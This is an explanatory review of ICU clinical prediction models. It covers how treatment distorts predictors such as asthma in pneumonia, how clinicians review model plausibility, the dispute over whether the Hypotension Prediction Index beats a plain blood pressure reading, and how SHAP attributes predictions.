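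When a variable is both a predictor and part of the outcome definition, researchers can check how much the full model adds to that variable alone. In *Expert Augmented Prediction of Circulatory and Respiratory Instability*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) predicted episodes in which mean arterial pressure fell below 65 mmHg, or oxygen saturation below 90%, for more than a minute and clinicians judged that treatment was warranted. Their predictors came from heart rate, blood pressure, breathing rate and oxygen saturation, so two of the four vital signs were also in the definition. In patients from Boston, the full model had an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.68 for a model using blood pressure alone, so the overlap explains only part of the performance.

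### Why asthma seemed to protect patients with pneumonia

A large project in the mid-1990s compared ways of predicting death from pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project also tested a method that produced readable rules, one of which predicted a lower risk of dying for patients with a history of asthma.

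The pattern in the data was real because doctors usually sent patients with asthma and pneumonia straight to the ICU, where aggressive care brought their death rate below that of other patients. Suppose 25% of them would die if sent home but only 6% die after intensive care, compared with 11% of other patients. A model trained on these records would rank the asthma patients among those at lowest risk, and a hospital that used it to decide who can go home would send them home without the intensive care they need.

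The project's researchers dropped the neural networks and used logistic regression instead. That model also gave asthma a protective weight, but anyone could see the weight and change it. The researchers could have corrected the asthma error in the neural networks too, for instance by retraining without that variable, but they worried that they couldn't tell what else the networks had learned.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the problem with a generalised additive model. It replaces each weight in a logistic regression with a curve that the software learns from the data:

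log-odds of death = b₀ + f₁(age) + f₂(asthma) + f₃(heart rate) + …

Plotting each curve shows how much the predictor raises or lowers the predicted risk at every value. The researchers also added a few curves for pairs of predictors. The AUROC was 0.857, compared with 0.843 for logistic regression, so making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here. Asthma again lowered the predicted risk, as did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, earlier and more aggressive care, but hadn't confirmed it. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they believe the 1990s neural network had also learned that chest pain and heart disease lower the risk. Nobody had noticed, because the rule-based method produced no rule about either.

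Treatment distorts ICU predictors. A mean blood pressure of 70 mmHg is reassuring in a patient on no drugs but alarming in one who needs a high dose of noradrenaline to reach it. Treatment also changes the outcomes a model learns from. Wang, Gu and colleagues had to count a case as a non-event if early treatment prevented a collapse. If staff respond fastest to certain warning signs, those signs will look less dangerous in the data than they are.

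The asthma curve can be deleted without shifting the predictions overall, because the software centres each curve on zero. Redrawing it to show a higher risk would require an estimate that the data can't provide, because few of the patients with asthma went without intensive care. If the model is refitted without asthma, it could assign the false protective effect to wheezing and chronic lung disease, which the dataset also records, much as LASSO can select lactate in place of base deficit or the reverse.

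### How to run a plausibility review

Papers often mention plausibility without saying how anyone judged it. For example, in *Toward transparent clinical decision support in the ICU*, Gallardo Gómez, Díaz and colleagues (2025) predicted death within 72 hours in 106,449 eICU patients. They chose random forests (averages of many decision trees) partly for the "biological plausibility" of the predictions. A reader can't weigh such a claim without knowing who judged the predictions and what they would have rejected.

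Hegselmann and colleagues note that no rigorous set of rules exists for this kind of inspection. The following procedure combines steps from published reviews with precautions that their problems suggest:

1. The developers describe each predictor in plain words, with its unit, its source, the share of missing values and a histogram.
2. Several clinicians, working separately and without seeing the model's weights, write down what they expect. Should the risk rise or fall with this variable, and by roughly how much? Is the relationship a straight line or a curve? How long before the event should the change appear?
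3. They also check that the value would be in the record when the model runs. A laboratory result is available when the laboratory reports it, which may be an hour or more after a nurse draws the blood.
4. The developers reveal the weights or curves and list the disagreements, starting with those on which the clinicians agreed with one another and the model differed.
5. The group traces each disagreement to a data error, a care process or possible new physiology. It should accept the last explanation only if the pattern recurs in another hospital's data.
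6. The developers remove or redefine the suspect predictors, refit the model and repeat the review, because other variables may have taken over. They compare performance before and after on patients whose data played no part in the review.

For a model that predicts sepsis some hours ahead, part of the completed form might look like this:

| Predictor | What clinicians expect | Decision |
|---|---|---|
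| Latest lactate value | Risk rises with the level | Keep |
| Body temperature | Risk rises at both extremes | Keep, but as a curve, since a single weight can't represent this |
| Lactate measured (yes/no) | Risk is higher because staff are worried | Remove if hospitals differ in when they order the test |
| Antibiotic started | Risk is higher because this is part of the definition | Remove |
| Latest creatinine value | Risk rises with the level | Test the model with and without it, since creatinine is also in the organ-failure score that defines sepsis |

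### What clinicians removed from three ICU models

Hegselmann and colleagues gave the most detailed account of such a review. They predicted which patients would return to intensive care or die within three days of leaving the ICU, using 15,589 stays, 5.7% of which had that outcome. Their model was an explainable boosting machine, a generalised additive model whose curves each combine many small decision trees. Automatic selection reduced 1,423 candidates to 80 curves for single predictors and five for pairs of predictors. Two senior physicians and the model's developer then reviewed all 85 curves in four hours, about three minutes each.

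The reviewers had agreed on four grounds for concern: a curve might reproduce inequalities in care, reflect an artefact of data collection, contradict medical knowledge or be impossible to interpret. They found at least one of these problems in 33 curves and removed 18, including all five for pairs of predictors. Some removals depended on local knowledge. Five curves concerned partial thromboplastin time, a measure of how quickly blood clots, and one of them gave a lower risk to patients whose highest value was between 82.5 and 115.5 seconds. The reviewers saw from the histograms that the hospital had changed its measurement procedure in 2019, so the curves would not hold for future patients. Another curve raised the risk for a median haematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells) between about 25% and 28.5% and lowered it just below that range, where a doctor would expect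 a higher risk.

The AUROC rose from 0.646 with all 85 curves to 0.680 after the clinical review. Removing the five pair curves accounts for essentially all of this gain, because the model had scored 0.681 before the developers added them. Removing the other 13 curves left the AUROC unchanged and lowered the area under the precision–recall curve from 0.130 to 0.119. That measure summarises positive predictive value across all levels of sensitivity, and a model with no skill would score about 0.057 here. The drop is well within the variation between the study's data splits. The review therefore did little or no harm to the model's performance, but there is no evidence that it made the model more accurate. The researchers then retrained the model on Boston data, so its AUROC of 0.760 there doesn't show how well the reviewed version would perform at another hospital without retraining.

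Digitale and colleagues used software to turn decision trees into short rules, each describing a subgroup of children, and LASSO selected 46 of these rules. Twenty-five clinicians (19 physicians, four nurses and two respiratory therapists) saw typical values for each subgroup and for all the children. They rated the subgroup's chance of successful extubation on a five-point scale, without seeing the model's estimates. This took a median of 20 minutes. Their average ratings explained 66% of the variation in the actual success rates.

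The researchers ranked the rules by the clinicians' ratings and by the observed success rates, then divided each difference in rank by the spread of the ratings. The result is largest for rules that the clinicians rated similarly but that ranked very differently by success rate. Removing the three most disputed rules lowered the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.814 at the original hospital, which could be due to chance, and raised it from 0.791 to 0.799 at the other. The increase was statistically significant, but the researchers consider it too small to matter clinically. They also tried seven versions of the adjustment without separate data for choosing between them, so the best version probably looks slightly better than it is. Both units belong to the same academic health system.

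Wang, Gu and colleagues went furthest in letting clinicians change a model. Three clinicians scored 389 rules for plausibility from 1 to 3, and the team ended with 180 rules. Their plausibility criterion removed only rules that had the lowest score and were also in the least accurate third. It could account for at most 130 of the 209 dropped rules, so other exclusions must have removed at least 79. They mention only one, for rules in which the same vital sign both rose and fell. A panel of 15 clinicians then rewrote the conditions of the remaining rules, and the developers searched again for the best thresholds.

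The F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value, rose from 0.52 to 0.56 on test patients from the same hospital. Because the team deleted, rewrote and retuned rules, nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the plausibility scores. In the Boston data, the final system had an F1 score of 0.53, compared with 0.48 for the original random forest at its best threshold, but its median warning time was 20 minutes, half that of the random forest.

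### Can the reviewers be trusted?

Reviewers disagree with one another. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* compared classifiers trained on the separate judgements of 11 ICU clinicians. On outside data, the classifiers' average agreement was 0.255, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Hegselmann and colleagues expect low agreement for their own review too, because most curves had some flaw and the team had to decide which flaws were serious. A review by two people at one hospital therefore partly reflects their own views.

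Clinicians also explain results after the fact. The Münster team noticed that its members tended to explain curves without clear evidence for the explanation. When a curve was hard to interpret, they were more inclined to trust that the software had found something useful. This is the main reason to ask clinicians what they expect before they see the result. Another safeguard would be to include a few curves with the direction reversed and count how many the reviewers still find reasons for.

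It can be hard to tell whether a model's rule or the clinicians who dispute it are right. The most disputed rule in the extubation study covered lightly sedated children who had been on the ventilator for only 12 hours. Clinicians rated their chances among the best of any group, but none of these children in the training data had come off the ventilator successfully 12 hours later. Digitale and colleagues suspect that the clinicians misread "12 hours" as a sign that the child was ready. Yet the success rate in the same subgroup was 20% among later patients at the same hospital and 40% at the second hospital, so the clinicians were right to doubt that the rate was zero.

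A plausible predictor still needs to be tested elsewhere. Clotting time is a sensible predictor, but it failed in Münster because the measurement changed. A more plausible model also doesn't necessarily predict better. Van der Meijden (2021) found in *Explainable AI for Predicting ICU Readmission* that explanations from XGBoost, a method based on decision trees, matched ICU physicians' reasoning better than those from logistic regression or neural networks. However, XGBoost was no better than logistic regression at ranking patients or at calibration.

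The best argument for clinical review is that it may catch patterns that hold only in the development data. *Towards an early warning system for monitoring of cancer patients* describes an earlier study in which people rated machine-made rules. Their ratings didn't improve predictions on the original test set but did on a different sample. Digitale and colleagues found the same result, with a very small gain. These two results are encouraging but too few to establish that reviewed models generalize better to new data.

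### A marker is not a target

An implausible predictor can still be useful. In the slides for his talk *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) calls the unrepaired pneumonia model a good one for health insurers. An insurer wants to know how many patients will die under current care, and patients with asthma do die less often. The model needs repair, however, before anyone uses it to decide on treatment. Whether a care-process variable belongs in a model therefore depends on the decision the model will inform. "Lactate measured" may be acceptable for forecasting how many beds a unit will need next week, as long as ordering habits stay the same, but it is of little use in an alarm for the doctor who ordered the test.

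A plausible predictor does not show what would happen if staff changed it. A high dose of noradrenaline predicts death because the sickest patients need the most, and stopping the infusion could kill them. Base deficit also predicts death, but infusing bicarbonate lowers it without treating the shock that caused it. A prediction model estimates the risk among patients who have a certain value, P(death | X = x), whereas choosing a treatment requires the risk if staff bring a patient to that value, P(death | do(X = x)). These risks are equal only if nothing else that affects survival, such as the severity of the illness, also affects X.

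A plausibility review can't close this gap and may encourage the mistake, because a predictor that makes physiological sense looks like something to treat. Deciding whether to lower a patient's lactate, or to send a patient with asthma home, requires a randomised trial or a careful comparison of similar patients who received different care.

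## How does the Hypotension Prediction Index compare with a plain blood pressure reading?

The most obvious predictor of hypotension (low blood pressure) is current blood pressure, which is already on the monitor. A hospital that buys software to predict hypotension therefore needs to know how much better the software does than that reading. This has been disputed since 2022 for the Hypotension Prediction Index, which Edwards Lifesciences built into its HemoSphere monitor. Most of the evidence comes from operating theatres and only a little from ICUs.

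### From a pressure curve to a score

The index uses the arterial waveform, the curve of pressure within each heartbeat, which a catheter in an artery records. It predicts hypotension, defined as a mean arterial pressure (the average over the whole heartbeat) below 65 mmHg for at least one minute. *Performance of the Hypotension Prediction Index May Be Overestimated* (Enevoldsen and Vistisen, 2022) reports that the developers calculated 3,022 features of the waveform and 2,603,125 combinations of them, then reduced these to 23 for a logistic regression. The monitor shows the result as a number from 0 to 100 and by default raises an alarm at about 85.

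Feras Hatib, who led the development, told Healthcare IT News in *Hypotension can be fatal, but machine learning can detect it early* that the team used data from 1,334 patients and sequential feature selection, which builds up a list of predictors step by step. There were almost two thousand candidate predictors for every patient. With so many correlated candidates, another sample of patients would probably have produced a different set of 23 predictors, but outsiders can't check this because the formula is a trade secret.

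In patients from outside the development data, the index predicted hypotension five minutes ahead with an AUROC of 0.95. At one threshold on the ROC curve, it caught more than 60% of hypotensive events with a specificity of about 100%, meaning practically no false alarms. Enevoldsen and Vistisen doubted that any model could predict so many events with such certainty, and they looked for the explanation in how the developers had chosen their data.

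### Why a reading below 75 always meant trouble

Their objection runs as follows:

1. The developers found every period of at least a minute with a mean pressure below 65 mmHg. The reading 5, 10 or 15 minutes earlier became an event sample, whatever the pressure was at that moment.
2. For the non-events, they looked for 30-minute periods in which the pressure stayed above 75 mmHg throughout, at least 20 minutes away from any hypotension. The midpoint of each period became a non-event sample.
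3. Every non-event sample therefore had a pressure above 75, while an event sample could have any pressure.
4. In these data, a reading below 75 was always followed by hypotension.
5. A model trained on the data can learn this rule, and a test that selects its samples in the same way will reward it. Below 75, the other waveform features can only make a perfect prediction worse.

Suppose researchers record the mean pressure at 1,000 moments during surgery, and hypotension follows 100 of them within a few minutes.

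| Pressure now | Hypotension follows | No hypotension | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65–75 mmHg | 60 | 140 | 200 |
| Above 75 mmHg | 40 | 760 | 800 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

An alarm that goes off at 75 mmHg or below has a sensitivity of 60%, a specificity of 84% (760 of 900) and a positive predictive value of 30% (60 of 200). The developers' rule for non-events removes the 140 moments when the pressure was low but recovered. Under that rule, the same alarm still has a sensitivity of 60%, but its specificity and positive predictive value both rise to 100%. Its AUROC, which for a yes-or-no alarm is the average of sensitivity and specificity, rises from 0.72 to 0.80.

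The missing 140 moments also limit what the model can learn. When the pressure is 70, a doctor wants to know whether it is about to fall further or recover. The shape of the waveform might show which, but a model can't learn this without examples of low pressures that recovered. Enevoldsen and Vistisen suspect that the selection kept the model from learning most of what the waveform could have added, leaving the index little more than a transformed pressure reading.

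This differs from ordinary outcome leakage because a doctor would have the pressure reading in time, and it was the choice of samples that revealed the outcome.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen tested the idea on simulated pressures that predicted hypotension only modestly. When they removed the non-events below 75 mmHg, the AUROC rose markedly and the curve took on the same skewed shape as the published one. The simulation shows that this selection could produce such a curve, but finding out how much of the real index's performance it explains requires real patients and a different kind of validation.

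### Backward and forward validation

The developers validated the index backward, using a case-control design. They chose events and non-events, then looked up the index's earlier values. Forward validation starts from each index value or alarm, as a nurse does, and checks whether hypotension follows within a set time.

A backward analysis ignores most of the values that staff would see, because most moments are neither five minutes before hypotension nor in the middle of a stable half-hour. It also can't give a meaningful positive predictive value, since the researchers decide how many non-events to include. The original study reported a positive predictive value of 93.2% for index values above 39. A later study by Ranucci and colleagues, also starting from selected events, reported 12.6% for values above 85, although a higher threshold should give fewer false alarms. Enevoldsen and Vistisen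 warn against interpreting either figure as the probability of hypotension in a monitored patient.

The clearest comparison of the two approaches in ICU patients is an Amsterdam master's thesis, *Validation of the Hypotension Prediction Index on the Intensive Care Patient Population* (Ligtenberg, 2021), which applied both to the same index at the same alarm threshold. Looking back from ten minutes before each event gave a sensitivity of 0.83 and a positive predictive value of 1.00. Judging every prediction by what came after it gave a sensitivity of 0.59 and a positive predictive value of 0.41. The results also depended heavily on the definition of a non-event. With non-events required to stay above 75 mmHg, the area under the precision–recall curve was 0.82, but it dropped to 0.31 once that minimum was set at 65 mmHg. Ligtenberg still concluded that the results supported introducing the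 index in the ICU, but left its best threshold and clinical benefit to later studies.

Forward validation also has a weakness, because it counts a false alarm if a doctor gives a vasopressor after an alarm and the pressure never falls. In *Comparison of differences in cohort (forwards) and case control (backwards) methodological approaches*, Davies, Sessler and colleagues (2024) had no treatment records, so they assumed that staff had intervened whenever a pressure below 75 mmHg rose abruptly, for example by more than 5 mmHg within 20 seconds. Their results hardly changed when they dropped this assumption. The problem also affects any alarm based on the pressure itself, so it matters less when researchers compare the index with such an alarm.

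### The index against the pressure itself

The original study didn't report how well the current mean pressure predicted hypotension. It compared the index with the change in pressure over a few minutes, which was a poor predictor. Enevoldsen and Vistisen found eight later validation studies, only one of which compared the index with current pressure. In that study, led by Davies in 2020, the index had an AUROC of 0.926 and mean pressure had 0.807. Only the curve for the index had the suspicious skew, and the published methods were too brief to explain why.

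Ranucci and colleagues, studying heart and vascular surgery, avoided the selection problem by taking readings 5 to 7 minutes before non-events as well as events. The index had an AUROC of 0.768. This is probably more realistic, but it is based on only 77 hypotensive events, and the researchers did not calculate an AUROC for blood pressure.

Later studies that compared the two directly found almost no difference. Mulder, Harmannij-Markusse and colleagues, in *The Hypotension Prediction Index is equally effective in predicting intraoperative hypotension* (2024), monitored 100 patients during non-cardiac surgery. For predicting hypotension within five minutes, the AUROC was 0.89 for the index and 0.88 for mean pressure. An alarm set at a mean pressure of 73 mmHg would have agreed with the index's default alarm 97% of the time. The positive predictive value was 31.9% for the index and 32.9% for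 a pressure alarm at 72 mmHg, so about two in three alarms would be false with either method. The change in pressure, which was the comparator in the original study, had an AUROC of only 0.66.

AUROCs don't show how early an alarm comes or how often it is false. Rellum, Noteboom and colleagues (2025), in *The hypotension prediction index versus mean arterial pressure in predicting intraoperative hypotension*, therefore compared specific alarms in 91 patients who had 448 hypotensive events during non-cardiac surgery. They counted an alarm as correct only if it stayed on until hypotension began. The index sounds an alert as soon as it reaches 85 and shows a pop-up message if it stays there for 40 seconds.

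| Alarm | Average warning | Events missed | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Index at 85 or above for 40 seconds | 2.6 min | 1.1% | 56% |
| Index at 85 or above | 2.4 min | 1.1% | 31% |
| Mean pressure below 70 mmHg | 1.8 min | 1.4% | 32% |
| Mean pressure below 72 mmHg | 2.2 min | 0.8% | 27% |
| Mean pressure below 75 mmHg | 3.5 min | 3.0% | 20% |

The pop-up message's advantage over the pressure alarms came from its 40-second delay. When Rellum and colleagues required the pressure to stay low for 40 seconds too, the pressure alarms had similar warning times, missed events and positive predictive values. A hospital choosing between the alerts that monitors now offer still has some reason to prefer the pop-up message, but a manufacturer could add the same delay to an ordinary alarm without any machine learning. The warnings also came only two or three minutes ahead, which may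 be enough time to give a drug but is much less than the 15 minutes for which studies usually test the index.

### The defence by Davies and colleagues

Davies and colleagues responded to the criticism in 2024 by running both kinds of validation on pooled data from nine earlier studies. They had 2,022 patients, of whom 1,683 were having surgery and 339 (17%) were in an ICU, and more than four million readings, one every 20 seconds. These are the AUROCs in patients with an arterial catheter:

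| Time before hypotension | Index, backward | Index, forward | Mean pressure, forward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.957 | 0.923 | 0.932 |
| 10 minutes | 0.933 | 0.923 | 0.929 |
| 15 minutes | 0.929 | 0.926 | 0.932 |

Forward validation lowered the AUROC only slightly, and Davies and colleagues conclude that the index predicts hypotension accurately whichever method researchers use. This fairly answers the claim that the selection produced most of the high AUROC. It does not show that the index adds anything, because mean pressure did just as well in the same data, and the 2020 gap between AUROCs of 0.926 and 0.807 had disappeared.

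One of several arguments against substituting pressure for the index is that the index isn't a copy of it. None of the index's 23 features is the mean, upper or lower pressure itself, mean pressure explains 77% of the variation in the index, and at a pressure of 75 mmHg the index can be anywhere from 7 to 98. So the index does contain information that mean pressure doesn't. But the dispute is about readings below 75 mmHg, and the 97% agreement that Mulder and colleagues found suggests that the additional information rarely changes whether the alarm sounds.

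Davies and colleagues also argue that the high AUROC of pressure is a statistical artefact. Any variable that changes gradually predicts its own future values, and heart rate and stroke volume (the blood pumped per beat) did so equally well in their data. For example, a pressure falling from 80 to 64 usually has to pass through 70. Their point is correct, but it doesn't make the warning less useful to a doctor. The index may work the same way, since the software calculates it from the same pressure curve.

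Their practical argument is that a pressure alarm would lead to overtreatment. Only 18% of readings of exactly 72 mmHg were followed by hypotension within 15 minutes, so a doctor who treated every one would give unnecessary drugs in the other 82%. That is a good reason not to treat every such reading, but in the studies by Mulder and Rellum, the index's immediate alarm was false about as often as a pressure alarm at 72 mmHg, so the same objection applies to the index.

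Davies and colleagues did find one advantage for the index over pressure. They used a reclassification analysis, which counts how many predictions one method moves to the correct side of an alarm threshold compared with another. The index was 7.6% better when they gave false alarms and missed events equal weight, and 45% better when they weighted the two 10 to 1 in favour of avoiding false alarms. These results also depend on the thresholds, and a difference that grows sixfold with the weighting is weak support for claiming that the index is better in general.

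Edwards Lifesciences employed five of the 14 authors and paid the publication fee, yet the study's figures are among the strongest evidence that a plain pressure reading predicts hypotension as well as the index does. The company's product page, *Acumen Hypotension Prediction Index software*, still presents the index as a better predictor than mean pressure, based on a retrospective study at two centres. In *The hypotension prediction index is not a validated predictor of hypotension*, Vistisen and Enevoldsen (2024) report that an erratum has retracted the main conclusion of one published validation study. They want the developers to validate the index again or rebuild it, and judge it by what it adds to a simple alarm between 70 and 75 mmHg.

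### Trials during surgery

An index that predicts hypotension no better than a blood pressure reading could still help patients if it prompts doctors to act sooner. Several randomised trials have tested this during surgery, and nearly all compared the index plus a treatment protocol with usual care.

The early results were mixed. In the HYPE trial of 60 patients having non-cardiac surgery, the median time with hypotension was 8.0 minutes with the index and 32.7 minutes with standard care, according to the review *Artificial intelligence and its clinical application in Anesthesiology*. A larger trial in 214 patients found no difference. The *acumen hpi software bibliography* from BD, the company that now sells the software, attributes this to doctors not using the index, and adds that hypotension halved when the analysis included only episodes in which they intervened. That explanation is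 plausible, but the analysis is no longer a randomised comparison. The episodes in which doctors intervened may have differed from the others in many ways, including how easy they were to treat.

Enevoldsen and Vistisen offer another explanation for the successful trials. The doctors using the index may have paid more attention to blood pressure, and an ordinary alarm at 75 mmHg might have had the same effect. They also point to a trial in which patients in the index group spent more time with high blood pressure, a sign of overtreatment.

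*Hemodynamic Management Guided by the Hypotension Prediction Index in Abdominal Surgery* (Ripollés-Melchor, Tomé-Roca and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial, which measured harm to the kidneys because low blood pressure can reduce their blood supply. The trial randomised patients at 27 hospitals in Spain and one in Jordan and analysed 917. All were having planned abdominal surgery and were at least 65 years old or seriously ill. In the index group, doctors followed a protocol for giving fluids or drugs when the index exceeded 80. In the other group, they followed local practice and could use any monitor except the index. Within seven days, 28 of 459 patients (6.1%) in the index group and 32 of 458 (7.0%) in the other group had moderate or severe kidney injury. Complications of any kind affected 31.9% of the index group and 29.7% of the other group. Five patients in the index group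 and four in the other group died within 30 days, and the median hospital stay was six days in both groups.

The trial had only 60 cases of kidney injury, too few to rule out a useful effect. The risk ratio was 0.89, with a confidence interval from 0.54 to 1.49, so the index could have almost halved the risk or raised it by half. The researchers also did not record blood pressure during the operations or whether doctors followed the protocol, so it is impossible to tell whether the index failed to prevent hypotension or prevented it without helping the kidneys.

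A meta-analysis of eight trials with 1,534 patients does not settle this either (Ripollés-Melchor, Zorrilla-Vaca and colleagues, 2025, *Impact of hypotension prediction index-guided management on intraoperative hypotension and postoperative outcomes*). Using the index shortened the time patients spent with blood pressure below 65 mmHg by about 20 minutes on average. It had no clear effect on kidney injury (odds ratio 0.85, confidence interval 0.64 to 1.13), complications (1.10, 0.83 to 1.46) or deaths. But the 28-hospital trial supplied 917 of the 1,310 patients behind the kidney result and none of the 617 behind the blood pressure result, so the two findings come largely from different patients. The researchers rate the blood pressure results at high risk of bias because doctors knew which patients had the index and their treatment decisions determined the outcome.

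*Year in Review 2025* describes a smaller trial that measured both hypotension and kidney injury in 150 people having lung surgery. A protocol that began treatment when the index reached 70 reduced the number and total length of hypotensive episodes. Kidney injury occurred in 5 of 75 patients with the index and 3 of 71 without it. These are too few cases to show harm, but there was no sign of a benefit to the kidneys.

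### Trials that include the ICU

ICU patients may have low blood pressure for days, often while already on a vasopressor, so results from a few hours of surgery may not apply to them. The trials that follow patients into the ICU have mostly enrolled people recovering from heart surgery.

HYPE-2 is the most relevant of them. Its registration, *Hypotension Prediction 2 Study in Cardiac Surgery and Postoperative ICU Admission (HYPE-2)*, lists 130 adults having planned coronary bypass surgery, some with a valve operation as well. The trial covered the operation, except for time on the heart-lung machine, and time on a ventilator in the ICU afterwards. Doctors in both groups aimed for a mean pressure of at least 65 mmHg. In the index group they also began treatment when the index reached 75, with training and a flowchart to help them judge whether the cause was too little fluid, a weak heartbeat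 or slack blood vessels. The main outcome was the time-weighted average of hypotension, which is the average depth below 65 mmHg multiplied by the time spent below it, divided by the total monitoring time.

*Effect of a Machine Learning-Derived Early Warning Tool With Treatment Protocol* (*Critical Care Medicine*, 2025) tested the index together with a treatment flowchart. The control group had neither the flowchart nor an earlier pressure alarm, so the design cannot separate the effect of the index from the effect of telling doctors to look for a cause sooner. The main outcome was a blood pressure measurement, not survival or organ function.

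Two other trials have the same limitation. In its *HPI (Hypotension Prediction Index) Care Trial*, the manufacturer plans to compare the index with standard care in 350 heart surgery patients, in the operating theatre and the ICU. A pilot at the University of Calgary, *Goal-Directed Therapy Following Cardiac Surgery*, compared an index-based treatment plan with routine care in 100 ICU patients and finished in February 2025. All three trials exclude patients admitted to the ICU with sepsis, for whom hypotension is a central problem.

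### Does preventing hypotension help?

Every trial of the index assumes that patients do better if doctors prevent hypotension rather than only treating it when it happens. PRETREAT tested a version of this assumption without the index. In *Proactive vs Reactive Treatment of Hypotension During Surgery* (2025), Kant, van Klei and colleagues randomised adults having non-cardiac surgery at two Dutch hospitals. In the proactive group, the target mean pressure was 70 mmHg for patients at low predicted risk of hypotension, 80 for those at intermediate risk and 90 for those at high risk. In the other group, anaesthetists decided for themselves and generally tried to keep pressure above 65.

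The researchers stopped the trial after 3,247 of the planned 5,000 patients because it had almost no chance of finding a benefit. Six months after surgery, the average disability score, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 17.7 in the proactive group and 18.2 in the other group. The 0.5-point difference was far below the 5 points the researchers considered meaningful, and its credible interval ran only from 1.9 points in favour of proactive treatment to 0.9 against. None of the 23 secondary outcomes, which included complications and deaths, differed significantly.

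PRETREAT makes it harder to assume that fewer minutes of hypotension will mean better recovery. Low pressure may partly be a sign of a sicker patient or a harder operation rather than a cause of poor recovery. But PRETREAT does not show that the index is useless, because a fixed higher target for a whole operation is a different treatment from a dose of vasopressor when the pressure is about to drop, and none of this evidence comes from an ICU.

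### Choosing the comparator

The index looked impressive for years because researchers compared it with the change in pressure over three minutes or with usual care without an early alarm, both of which were easy to beat. A fair comparator is the best simple method that staff could use instead, tested on the same readings, with the same definition of an event and the same delay before the alarm sounds. The 40-second rule shows how easily a difference in testing can be mistaken for a benefit of machine learning.

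A complex model can outperform blood pressure alone, as the instability model of Wang, Gu and colleagues clearly did, although it predicted a broader outcome than hypotension. If a model and a blood pressure reading perform equally well, the reading is the better choice because it costs nothing extra and any doctor can see when it is wrong.

Impact trials should also compare the index with a plain blood pressure alarm. Mulder, Florax and colleagues published a protocol for such a trial, *Comparison of a mean arterial pressure alarm to the hypotension prediction index*, in January 2026. The trial assigns 142 patients having non-cardiac surgery to an alarm that sounds at an index above 85 or one that sounds at a mean pressure below 72 mmHg. The screen is partly covered so that doctors don't know which alarm they have, and they are free to ignore the alarm. The trial has a non-inferiority design,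 which tests whether one alarm is worse than the other by more than a set margin, and its main outcome combines the depth and duration of hypotension. The researchers will also compare high blood pressure and drug doses, which would reveal overtreatment. If the two alarms perform alike, hospitals would have little reason to pay for the index. But because both groups get an early alarm, the trial can't show whether early alarms help patients.

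## How can a neural network's prediction be checked for physiological sense?

The Münster reviewers could judge a predictor in about three minutes because it had its own curve. A neural network has neither curves nor a list of coefficients. Each node in its first layer adds up the inputs with its own set of weights and puts the sum through a non-linear function, and the next layer does the same with the results. Even a single node shows why no input has one fixed weight:

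h = max(0, 0.8 × lactate − 0.6 × blood pressure − 1)

A node in a neural network might take two inputs, lactate and blood pressure, each measured in standard deviations from the average. For a patient with a lactate of +1 and an average blood pressure, the node outputs 0, and a slightly higher lactate doesn't change that. For a patient with the same lactate and a blood pressure of −2, it outputs 1.0, and each further standard deviation of lactate adds 0.8. Real networks combine many such nodes. In *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) trained several networks to predict death in hospital from 48 hours of ICU data, and the smallest had 7,569 parameters.

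Developers can produce a post hoc explanation, which describes how a finished model arrived at a prediction, or test how the model behaves when something changes. ICU papers mostly report explanations, usually from off-the-shelf software, as Clark, Wragg and colleagues (2024) note in *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems*. The tests take more work but give better evidence of whether the model is safe to use.

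### How SHAP divides a prediction

The best-known post hoc method is SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. It borrows a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Here the payout is the difference between a patient's predicted risk and the average prediction, and the players are the inputs. The contribution of input i is

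φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ f(S and i) − f(S) ]

M is the number of inputs, and the sum covers every group S of inputs without i. f(S) is the average prediction when only the values in S are known. The fraction in front is the share of orderings of the inputs in which exactly those in S come before i.

Suppose a model uses lactate, blood pressure and age to predict a patient's risk of death. Its average prediction is 10%, and it predicts 46% for an 80-year-old with high lactate and low blood pressure.

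| Known values | Average prediction |
|---|---|
| None | 10% |
| Lactate | 22% |
| Blood pressure | 16% |
| Age | 13% |
| Lactate and blood pressure | 40% |
| Lactate and age | 25% |
| Blood pressure and age | 19% |
| All three | 46% |

Lactate adds 12 points if it comes first, 24 if it comes after blood pressure only, 12 if it comes after age only, and 27 if it comes last. Three inputs have six orderings, and lactate is first in two of them and last in two, so its contribution is (12 + 12 + 24 + 12 + 27 + 27) / 6 = 19 points. The same calculation gives 13 points for blood pressure and 4 for age. Adding these contributions to the baseline risk gives the predicted risk, 10 + 19 + 13 + 4 = 46. Lactate and blood pressure together raise the risk by 30 points, more than the 12 and 6 they add separately, and SHAP splits the excess between them.

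Lundberg and Lee proved that Shapley values are the only additive way to divide a prediction among its inputs that meets three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction, an absent input must get nothing, and an input's contribution must not fall if the model changes so that the input matters more. Predictions from a model that has learned absurd physiology can be divided just as consistently, so meeting these conditions does not show that the model makes physiological sense.

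Calculating exact Shapley values, which measure how much each input contributes to a prediction, takes eight averages for three inputs and more than a billion for 30. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) notes that the exact calculation is NP-hard, so in practice software has to approximate it. LIME, an older method, fits a simple regression to the model's predictions for artificial variations on one patient. Saliency maps colour each input by how strongly it affects the output, often measured by how much a tiny change in that input would move the prediction.

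### Where the contributions mislead

To calculate f(S), the software must account for the inputs that are not in S. Lundberg and Lee define f(S) as the average prediction among patients who have the same values for the inputs in S. This average is hard to estimate, so a common shortcut fills in the missing values from other patients, as if the inputs were independent. The two methods cause different problems when inputs are correlated.

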